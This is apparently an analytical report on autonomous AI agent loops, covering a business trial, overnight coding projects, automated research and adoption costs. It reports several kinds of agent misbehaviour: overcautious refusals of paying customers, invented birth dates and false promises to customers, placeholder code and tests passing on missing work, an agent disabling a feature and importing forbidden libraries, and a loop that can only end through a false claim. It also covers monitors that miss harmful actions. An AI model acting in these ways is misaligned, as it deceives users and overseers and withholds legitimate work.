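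The businesses opened on 30 November, and all 15 had lost money when the trial ended 77 hours later. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the losses Andon Labs lists for each business. The spending column is the sum of revenue and loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
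| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $1,410 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The conclusion was still correct for these 77 hours, since a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15, including Astra's. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is best at business, and ranking by revenue instead would put Claude first and Astra last.

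Astra was cautious in other ways, such as declining to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. It also read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, including in one case where a Santa actor was available in time. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, leads Andon Labs' simulated vending test, while Fable 5.2 finished 12th. In that test, the agent starts with a machine and a stream of customers, whereas in MMM-Bench it has to find both a product and the people who want it. That may be why success in one did not carry over to the other.

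Neon was the most independent of the three, but it was also the least honest and most needed watching. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Two forms and a few promises are weak evidence of a general tendency, however.

### Why all fifteen lost money

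New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, and the three-day trial left little time to learn which advertisements worked or to win repeat customers. More time would have helped only if Claude's businesses had earned more or spent less per sale, because at their existing rates a longer trial would have produced a larger loss. The business selling energy-code reports for building permits made four sales at an average of $79 and spent about $112 per sale. The funeral-program business made two sales at an average of $169 and spent about $420 per sale.

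All 12 sales in the trial came through Google advertisements, so the problem can be broken down further. If a share *r* of clicks leads to a sale, the average sale brings in *p* dollars, and each click costs *k* dollars, then

profit per click = *rp* − *k*

Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, which implies about 650 clicks. The average sale was worth $63, so each click brought in about $1.08. Claude spent about $2.64 per click, but this figure includes all its spending, so it somewhat overstates the cost of the advertisements.

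Faisal puts the typical conversion rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. Claude would have needed about 26 sales to match it, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The gap suggests that the websites, the offers or the choice of advertisements were weak, although many of the businesses behind the 4% have probably had months to improve theirs. Even at 4%, each click would have brought in only $2.54, and Claude's businesses would still have lost a little, before the cost of filling the extra orders. To avoid a loss, the agent would also have had to charge more, buy cheaper clicks or choose other products.

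Weak demand explains part of the result, since it is hard to sell from a new website with no reputation, but the agents' job included choosing something people wanted. Claude's agents found two products that customers would pay well for at short notice, which suggests more commercial sense than the final balances do. They then spent too much to reach those customers.

The rules are a less convincing explanation for the poor results. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers, which ruled out one way to find customers. But the agents in the second Bottleneck trial contacted strangers freely, sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. That trial used different models, so the comparison is rough. Astra did lose customers to the delivery rule, partly because it applied the rule more strictly than it had to.

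The reported loss of $2,742 excludes the cost of running the models, so the businesses lost more than that. If each agent used computing at the same rate as those in the seven-model Bottleneck trial, about $400 over 72 hours, computing for the 15 businesses would have cost around $6,400. Different models and workloads could change this estimate a lot, but computing may well have cost more than everything the agents bought.

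Andon Labs concludes that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results support the first claim well but give less support to the second, since the best seller recovered about 41 cents of every dollar it spent. Andon Labs also has a stake in the conclusion because it ran the trial on Pion, its own platform for autonomous companies, which it opened to outsiders in September through a waiting list. This is a reason to trust its unflattering numbers more than its forecast. The company acknowledges that large numbers of neglected autonomous businesses could cause more accidents, and it argues for building strong automatic monitoring first.

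A comparison with people would help most. If 15 people with the same $1,000, rules and 77 hours also lost money, the trial would mainly show that three days is too little time to start a company. If several of them made a profit, the trial would be much stronger evidence that the models lack commercial judgement.

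## Software and research projects done in unattended loops

An agent that writes code can run a test and find out in seconds whether the code works, while an agent that runs a shop may wait days to learn whether customers want its products. This quick feedback has let programmers leave coding loops running overnight, for weeks and in one case for three months. Most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the loops, though some published their code for others to inspect.

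### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, published the best-known method in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. As Huntley explains in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the whole program can be one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

In one kind of unattended loop, a script gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, then starts a new agent with the same file, and repeats this indefinitely. In Huntley's instructions for building a programming language, the operator first discusses the requirements with an agent, which writes them up as specification files. A planning run then compares the specifications with the existing code and lists what is missing, most important first. The operator then starts the script and leaves it running overnight.

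1. A new agent, with an empty context window, reads the instructions, the specifications and the plan.
2. It picks the item it considers most important, for example a missing function for sorting lists.
3. It has sub-agents search the code in case the function already exists.
4. It writes the function and a test, along with a note on why the test matters, because later agents won't know the reasoning.
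5. It runs the tests for that part of the program and tries to repair whatever fails.
6. When the tests pass, it updates the plan and saves the change in the project's version history.
7. The agent exits, and the script starts another one, which finds the same instructions but a slightly different plan and program.

Huntley insists on one item per pass, at least until the project is going well. When Huntley wrote the post, the instructions in use asked for ten items per pass.

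No agent works long enough to need compaction, so each one reads the original specifications and the actual code instead of a summary. It also never sees the previous agent's failed attempts, which could lead it into more errors. However, every agent has to reread the specifications, which Huntley admits is wasteful.

Mistakes in the files, however, carry over to each new agent. Huntley noticed only after a month that one specification defined the same keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, and the loop had wasted a lot of time on the contradiction. Agents also searched the code badly, concluded that a feature was missing and wrote it again. Huntley warned agents in the planning instructions that the plan might be wrong, and threw it out several times. With this method, mistakes persist in the files rather than in the conversation, so a person can at least find and correct them.

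Huntley did much of this correcting, watching the agents' output for bad habits and adding an instruction whenever one appeared. On some mornings the code did not compile, and Huntley had to choose between discarding the work and writing new instructions to rescue it. Once, the compilation errors filled Claude's context window, so Huntley had Google's Gemini turn them into a repair plan.

### What the small loops built

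The three-month loop produced Cursed, a language modeled on Go in which slang replaces the keywords, so that "true" becomes "based". Huntley reports in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* that it compiles to programs for macOS, Linux and Windows. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months* that it comes with more than 17 solutions to LeetCode's programming-interview puzzles. At launch, the editor extensions were half finished and much of the standard library was incomplete. Huntley's own sample program uses the words "struct" and "null", although the keyword list beside it gives "squad" and "nah", perhaps because the compiler accepts both.

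Cursed is a documented result, since anyone can download the code and run it. Huntley calls it cheap but gives no figure.

Another project's costs are clearer. At a hackathon in August 2025, a team used the same kind of loop to port software from one programming language or framework to another. *RepoMirror* (2026) reports six ports overnight and about 1,100 saved changes, for roughly $800. The Hacker News thread *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025) quotes the team's figure of $10.50 an hour for each agent, which implies about 76 hours of agent work. The team's list of ports, in *simonsays*, includes a TypeScript version of a browser-automation tool and a Python version of a library for AI applications. Porting suits a loop because the original program shows what the new one should do, but the list doesn't show whether the ports behave like the originals.

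*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), by a member of that team, also describes unsuccessful runs. Dex had one loop write specifications for a personal productivity tool and a second loop build it, without reading the specifications or the code. "The output sucked," and the specifications were "way off base". Another loop spent six hours making a company's messy interface code follow a written standard. The team liked the result but never used it, because colleagues had changed the same files in the meantime. Dex now prefers to run such a loop once a night and accept one small change each morning.

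The claim that a loop completed a $50,000 contract for $297 is only an anecdote. CodeSOTA's *What if the Secret to AGI Is the World's Dumbest Loop?* repeats it. In his original post, Huntley says only that a talented engineer used Ralph on a contract and got "the wildest ROI". Neither account identifies the client or the code. Even if the numbers are right, the $297 presumably covered the model but not the engineer who won the contract, specified the work and checked it.

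### A compiler and two browsers

Two much larger projects come with detailed reports, and the contrast between them is instructive. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. Each copy ran in its own loop and claimed a task by creating a small file, so that two agents would not do the same work. (One agent accidentally shut down the process that was running its own loop.)

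The other project is FastRender, a web browser by the coding-tool company Cursor. Lin announced it in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The announcement annoyed the programmer known as embedding-shapes so much that they built a smaller browser with a single agent, as Willison (2026) recounts in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*.

| | Anthropic's compiler | FastRender | The one-agent browser |
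|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | 1 |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run | Three days |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | About 1.6 million | 20,000 |
| Reported cost | Just under $20,000 | None given | None given |
| Human role | Wrote and improved the tests | Rewrote the instructions between runs | Directed the agent throughout |

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99% of most standard compiler tests. Carlini wrote none of its code but spent most of the effort on tests and on the agents' working environment. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the kernel, Carlini built a harness that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's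 compiler had handled, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Carlini, rather than the agents, devised this test, which was arguably the hardest step of the project.

Claude's compiler generates less efficient code than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off. The agents also could not get one component needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs under the size limit, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Toward the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

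FastRender had a worse reception. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported 34 errors when trying to compile it and found that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. The agents probably did compile their work, although embedding-shapes guesses that they never tried. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes hundreds of agents compiling at once and explains that Cursor accepted broken versions on purpose. When it had required every change to be perfect, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor instead relied on later agents to remove errors, and Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady. Lin also concedes that such a system needs a final clean-up before release, which the version Cursor showed the public seems to have lacked.

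The browser eventually worked in part. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reproduces Willison's notes from running it, in which Google's homepage looked mostly right but had a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) describes Lin demonstrating it a few days later on Wikipedia and CNN. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because an agent had disabled it while others were still building the JavaScript engine. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents had also imported outside libraries for parts of it. Lin attributes this to instructions that never said which libraries were off limits.

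The runs can fairly be called autonomous, because no person could steer one once it had begun, but the project as a whole needed a lot of human design. In an early version, 20 agents coordinated through a shared file and accomplished about as much as two or three, because they kept waiting for one another. Without a leader, they also avoided hard tasks. Cursor ended up with planning agents that divide the work and workers that each do one piece. It also changed models. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, although Anthropic's developer had found that it mostly did not stop early.

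Cursor doesn't say what all this cost. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows one of several machines after 46 hours, with what appear to be counts of 12.9 billion tokens sent and 514 million received. Carlini's entire compiler took 2 billion sent and 140 million received. At the prices Carlini paid, that one machine's usage would have cost between $70,000 and $130,000. Cursor used different models and may have paid much less, so this is only a rough guide to the scale.

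The one-agent browser could display Willison's blog almost correctly with about one eightieth as much code as FastRender. The two projects aren't directly comparable, because Cursor tried to implement far more of a browser's functions in FastRender and mainly wanted to study coordination. Still, the result suggests that the number of lines a swarm writes is a poor measure of what it has achieved. Fortune (2026) judged that such swarms were not ready for business use.

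### Experiments overnight

Machine-learning research suits unattended loops when each change can be judged by a single score. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. As VentureBeat describes it, an AI agent gets a script that trains a small language model and usually five minutes of computing per experiment. The agent changes the script, trains the model and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. It keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise, it reverts the change and tries something else.

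One overnight run completed 126 experiments. In a two-day run on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found around 20 real improvements, according to Data Science Dojo. About 3% of the experiments succeeded, a rate that would frustrate a person doing the work by hand but is little problem in an automated loop.

With so many failed changes, even slight noise in the score could make some useless ones look like improvements. Karpathy's improvements together shortened the model's training time. That is better evidence than 20 separate scores, but it doesn't show that each change helped.

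Fortune (2026) reports the objection that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that also search automatically for better models. The loops have the same structure, but a language model can also read the code and propose changes that nobody listed in advance.

Anthropic tried a less tidy problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. Its score, the "performance gap recovered", is

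(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves with correct training data. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the gap and one at 79.4% has recovered 0.97. These were the two results. Anthropic reports that two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and that agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas and ran the experiments, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

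The conclusion holds for finding methods that raise the score. The Decoder notes that the experiments used small models and that the gain vanished on a production model. The nine agents had access to a server that graded their attempts, so they may well have found methods specific to those models and data. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach by having Claude train models to do better on public tests of deception, flattery and similar faults, which again raises the question of whether the gains carry over beyond the tests.

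### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from any unattended loop so far is a mathematical proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. It shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the speed of an initially smooth flow can become infinite within a finite time ("blow up"). This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours.

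MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* explains that the agents tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex to combine promising ideas. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent, so the agents did a lot of private work for each message they sent. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, the output would cost about $6.5 million. This is consistent with the "millions of dollars" figure that OpenAI's executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

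OpenAI also published a version of the proof that the proof assistant Lean can check. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considers this the neglected part of the story, because such proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently. Without the Lean version, mathematicians would have had to check by hand an argument assembled from the work of thousands of agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce it after the agents had their solution. Since Lean checked only the finished argument, the agents must have relied largely on other ways of judging which ideas were promising during the search.

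People still chose the problem, and Quanta Magazine describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The credit is in dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, and that OpenAI denies this.

### How coding loops fail

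Few software projects have a checker as strict as Lean. Huntley complains that Claude tends to write placeholders, which compile and look finished but do nothing useful, and blames training that rewards code for compiling. Huntley's instructions forbid placeholders in capital letters and end with a threat to yell at the model, but early on, agents sometimes ignored the instructions.

When agents work in parallel, a faulty program has more ways to pass its tests. A team at the software company AgentField ran more than 30 agents at once and got back a proposed change that looked correct. The tests passed even though one agent had built its whole part on a module that another agent had never made available. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He worries about programmers releasing software they have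 never checked themselves.

A stricter rule can at least stop a loop from undoing its own work. Autoloop, a system from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, has agents rebuild the data-analysis library pandas in TypeScript. It never lets a test that has passed start failing. Carlini added a similar rule when new features began breaking old ones. Such rules protect only behavior that a test covers.

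Loops can also produce code that people find hard to maintain. Huntley responds by asking "by whom?", since he thinks another loop can repair whatever the first one got wrong. Carlini's experience counts against this, at least for the models of early 2026, because repairs to the compiler eventually began to break other things frequently. One commenter in the Hacker News thread expects a new job for engineers that resembles "toxic site cleanup". Huntley also rejects the idea that loops make engineers unnecessary, and would not use Ralph on an existing code base.

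Leaving a loop running too long causes a different problem, which Huntley calls "overbaking". The agents run out of sensible work and add features nobody wanted, such as support for cryptography that resists quantum computers.

At the hackathon team's rate of $10.50 an hour, one forgotten agent costs about $250 a day. Carlini's 16 agents together cost about $1,400 a day. Commenters in the thread worry about huge bills, though none of these projects reports one. Deciding when to give up is harder. If each pass has a 1% chance of finishing the job, there is a 37% chance that 100 passes will all fail. After 100 failures, an operator still can't tell a difficult task from an impossible one, so it makes sense to set a spending limit before starting.

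Anthropic's official Ralph plugin, released in December 2025, handled this badly. It keeps the agent running until the agent states that a set condition, the "promise", is true. The post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes the plugin's instructions, which forbid a false statement "even if you believe you're stuck, the task is impossible" or the loop has run too long. A model given an impossible task can therefore end the loop only by lying.

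The post's main objection is about the model's welfare. When its author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to look for welfare concerns in the plugins, the model called the wording a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty". Asking for concerns is likely to produce some, so this is weak evidence that the loop harms the model. The practical objection is much stronger, because the operator pays for every pass a stuck agent makes and learns nothing from it. Letting the agent report that it is stuck, and why, would solve this without encouraging lies. The hackathon team's agents could stop themselves when they were stuck. Dex separately complained that the plugin missed the point of Ralph, which is to give each small piece of work its own context window.

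### The runs nobody writes up

People are much more likely to write about a loop that worked than one that didn't. Suppose 1,000 people leave a loop running overnight and 100 get something useful. If half of those 100 write about it but only 2% of the other 900 do, there will be 50 reports of success and 18 of failure. A reader would conclude that loops work about three-quarters of the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

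Even honest reports usually give only the cost of the run that succeeded. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, which could not produce a compiler that built large programs, and the $20,000 covers only Opus 4.6. OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, more than they used on the Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody knew beforehand which problem the agents would solve, so the cost of the proof should arguably include some of those tokens. A published project may also not have been properly tested. Dex built several versions of a tool in a live demonstration on 1 January 2026 and, when writing about it, had not yet checked whether any of them solved the problem.

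Controlled tests avoid some of this by setting the task in advance and counting failures. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code or using the internet, and the copy must pass hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines this way. A model can therefore rebuild a large program unattended, without a person improving the tests along the way, at least when the existing program defines exactly what the new one should do.

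## Adoption, costs and returns across the economy

Companies that sell agents keep usage records, which cover routine sessions as well as the ones people write about. These records measure how long agents run and how often people step in, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the work was worth doing. The companies also choose which numbers to publish.

### How long agents run between interventions

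Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls by customers' agents built on its models. In Claude Code, a *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and 45 minutes by January 2026, though that length then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. A 45-minute turn lasts about as long as 60 median turns, so long turns make up a much larger share of agents' running time than of their turns.

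Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Another is METR's estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, although Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't measure running time. Anthropic's records of its own staff are more useful. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models also improved over those months, so this doesn't show that the staff had been too cautious before.

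Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. That may be true of many of them, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user who returns after a break and stops a stuck agent also counts as interrupting. Auto mode became the default for many customers in August 2026, after the period these figures cover, so any later rise in automatic approval would be weaker evidence of trust.

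Claude also often stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing passwords or access. In an unattended loop nobody answers, so the agent has to guess, work around the obstacle or give up.

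Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes misclassified them as involving a person. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where approving each step is less practical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and most of these were presumably harmless.

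Nearly half of the calls Anthropic sampled were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because each call counts separately, an agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for more than one that finishes a job in three steps. The figures therefore describe agents' activity in early 2026 and can't show what share of businesses run agents unsupervised.

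Use has grown since. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. People also give agents bigger tasks. According to OpenAI, about 70% of Codex users had given it a task that would take a person more than an hour by May 2026. In June, the heaviest 1% of users inside OpenAI each ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equal to seven or eight agents working eight hours each. One person can hardly follow that many agents closely, whatever the permission settings.

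### What the companies' percentages count

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. These figures look similar but count different things.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 90% (September 2026) | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Not part of the figure |
| Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Research and development work that Claude led | Give a high-level instruction and supervise |
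| Google DeepMind | About 88% (October 2026) | Code changes that still needed a person | Steer the agent or contribute |
| OpenAI | 3.1 (August 2026) | Eight-hour days of agent running time per human workday | Assign the work and step in when needed |

The first figure comes from the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, as described in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026). It measures who wrote the code, not whether a person supervised the work. If an engineer asks Claude for a change, demands two corrections and approves the final version, Claude wrote all of that code, but a person approved it before it went in. Conversely, an agent that answers customers' email all night may be completely unsupervised and write no code.

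The 26% comes closer to measuring autonomy. Anthropic estimated it using ratings from its own models. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while people supervise (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. In August, it did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*).

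But when a task runs "under human supervision", people may supervise it as a whole while most of its individual steps run unsupervised. About 30,000 agents were at work inside Anthropic in August, and the company analyzed more than a billion of their decisions. A person judging one decision per second would need over 30 years to review them all. Automatic monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000. 杨 points out that this is not an error rate, since it leaves out any harmful actions the monitors missed.

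AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by the news site Decrypt in October 2026. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90% figure, because a model can write every line of a change that a person still had to steer.

### More agent work and faster progress

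Running time is also a poor measure of results. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 measures how long agents run, so an agent that searches pointlessly all afternoon raises it as much as one that finds a bug. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI believes agents are speeding up its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments.

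A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains why. If a share *w* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*s*)

times as fast. If writing code takes 60% of an engineer's week and agents make it ten times as fast, the engineer's work as a whole becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time at all, the limit would be 2.5. The extra code also needs reviewing, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

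Measured time savings can also mislead. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long work in Claude Code transcripts would have taken people without AI, and warned that the result probably overstates the savings. The transcripts came from only seven METR employees, and the researcher had checked the judge against 34 known answers. Any such estimate also overstates savings if it counts the full time for tasks that people would have skipped without an agent.

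The best outside evidence on returns is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Globaia summarizes it, Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The speedup comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

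Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in October, according to Decrypt. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks or they refer to different measures.

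### Agents that act unprompted

Personal agents let people run language models unattended without writing a loop themselves. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, using whatever accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026). The agents' permissions vary by user, since connecting a calendar grants far less access than connecting a bank card and an inbox.

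Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's competing agent, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026). Setting up an account takes little commitment, and the number doesn't measure how many people still use the agent or let it spend money.

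Unless OpenAI loses money on Dots, its low price limits how much work an agent can do. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, about $50 per million output tokens, the $20 monthly subscription would cover 400,000 tokens, or about 13,000 a day, with nothing left for the text the agent reads. OpenAI may use cheaper models, and its own costs are probably lower than its public prices, so the actual limit may be higher. For the user, the agent's mistakes may cost more than the subscription, since one mistaken purchase could exceed a year's fees.

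### What heavy use costs

Professional use can cost far more. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, according to The Rundown AI. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some used up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000, $1.75 million and $5.75 million. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it pays to run the models, but a company without its own models would pay closer to the public price.

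When spending is this uneven, a few heavy users can push the total over a budget based on the typical user. The cost of a single loop is also hard to predict. Suppose each pass costs $10 and has a 10% chance of finishing the job. The average cost is $100, but 12% of jobs will need more than 20 passes and cost over $200. A spending cap prevents the worst overruns but also stops some runs that would have succeeded. A cap of $100 would stop 35% of these jobs before they finished, and a cap of $300 about 4%.

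### When a loop is cheaper than a person

Whether such spending pays off depends on how often agents complete real work. In October 2025, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure is a baseline and doesn't indicate the current rate.

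In newer figures from work inside OpenAI, Udinmwen reports that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The rate varies with the type of work. Agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

These rates are enough to work out an example. Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $100 an hour, including the employer's costs. Giving it to a loop means 15 minutes of writing instructions ($25), $40 of computing and 30 minutes of review ($50). If the review finds that the agent has failed, a person does the task from the beginning. With a success rate of *p*, the expected cost is

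$115 + (1 − *p*) × $300

and the loop is cheaper than a person if *p* is above 115/300, or about 38%.

| Success rate | Expected cost with the loop | Compared with a person at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 79%, as on training-run checks | $178 | Saves $122 |
| 46%, the overall rate | $277 | Saves $23 |
| 25%, as on complex inference coding | $340 | Loses $40 |

An operator who knew only the overall success rate would use the loop for everything and lose money on the hardest type of task. Cheaper computing would have a limited effect, because even if the model were free, the loop would need a 25% success rate to cover the time spent on instructions and review. If review took an hour instead of half an hour, the loop would lose money at the overall success rate.

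A reliable automatic test changes the result much more, because the loop can retry without taking up anyone's time. Suppose the operator allows three attempts and a person reviews only work that passes the test. If each attempt has an independent 46% chance of success, the loop succeeds 84% of the time. The expected cost falls to about $188, and the saving grows from $23 to as much as $112 with the same model. This estimate is optimistic, since some tasks are beyond a model however often it tries.

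Skipping the review saves $50 immediately. With no test and no reviewer, the job costs $65, but 54% of the results are wrong. The $235 saving disappears if a wrong result costs more than about $435 on average. Skipping the checks might be acceptable for a rough summary nobody depends on, but it would be a poor choice for software that handles payments.

### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people's habits and organizations change than on capability. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads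 to superintelligence.

The gap would explain why loops can prove theorems and port software but lose money running shops. If it persists, the use of unsupervised loops should spread quickly wherever a test can check the work, and more slowly where a person has to judge it. The human time in the break-even example would then remain the main cost of open-ended work, even as computing becomes cheaper.

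Others see little that would stop AI from taking over research, including open-ended work such as deciding which experiments are worth running. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing no clear bottleneck, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

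METR's assessment supports this view less than Mowshowitz suggests, because the doubled pace refers to well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues would also expect rapid progress. The rise in the share of work that Claude leads, from under 1% to 26% in six months, is better evidence that the gap could close, since research involves a lot of judgment. But people still supervised that work and may have supplied much of the judgment. METR's open-ended tests are also mixed evidence, since models' designs for AI evaluations have improved but are not yet useful.

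OpenAI's results don't fully fit either view. Inference code is easier to test than most work, since an engineer can measure whether it runs faster and gives the same answers, yet agents do badly at the complex tasks. They do well at checking training runs, which seems to require more judgment. The difficulty of the work clearly matters too, so an operator can't infer an agent's success rate from how easy the work is to check alone.

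## Security tests: hostile instructions and agents that exceed their permissions

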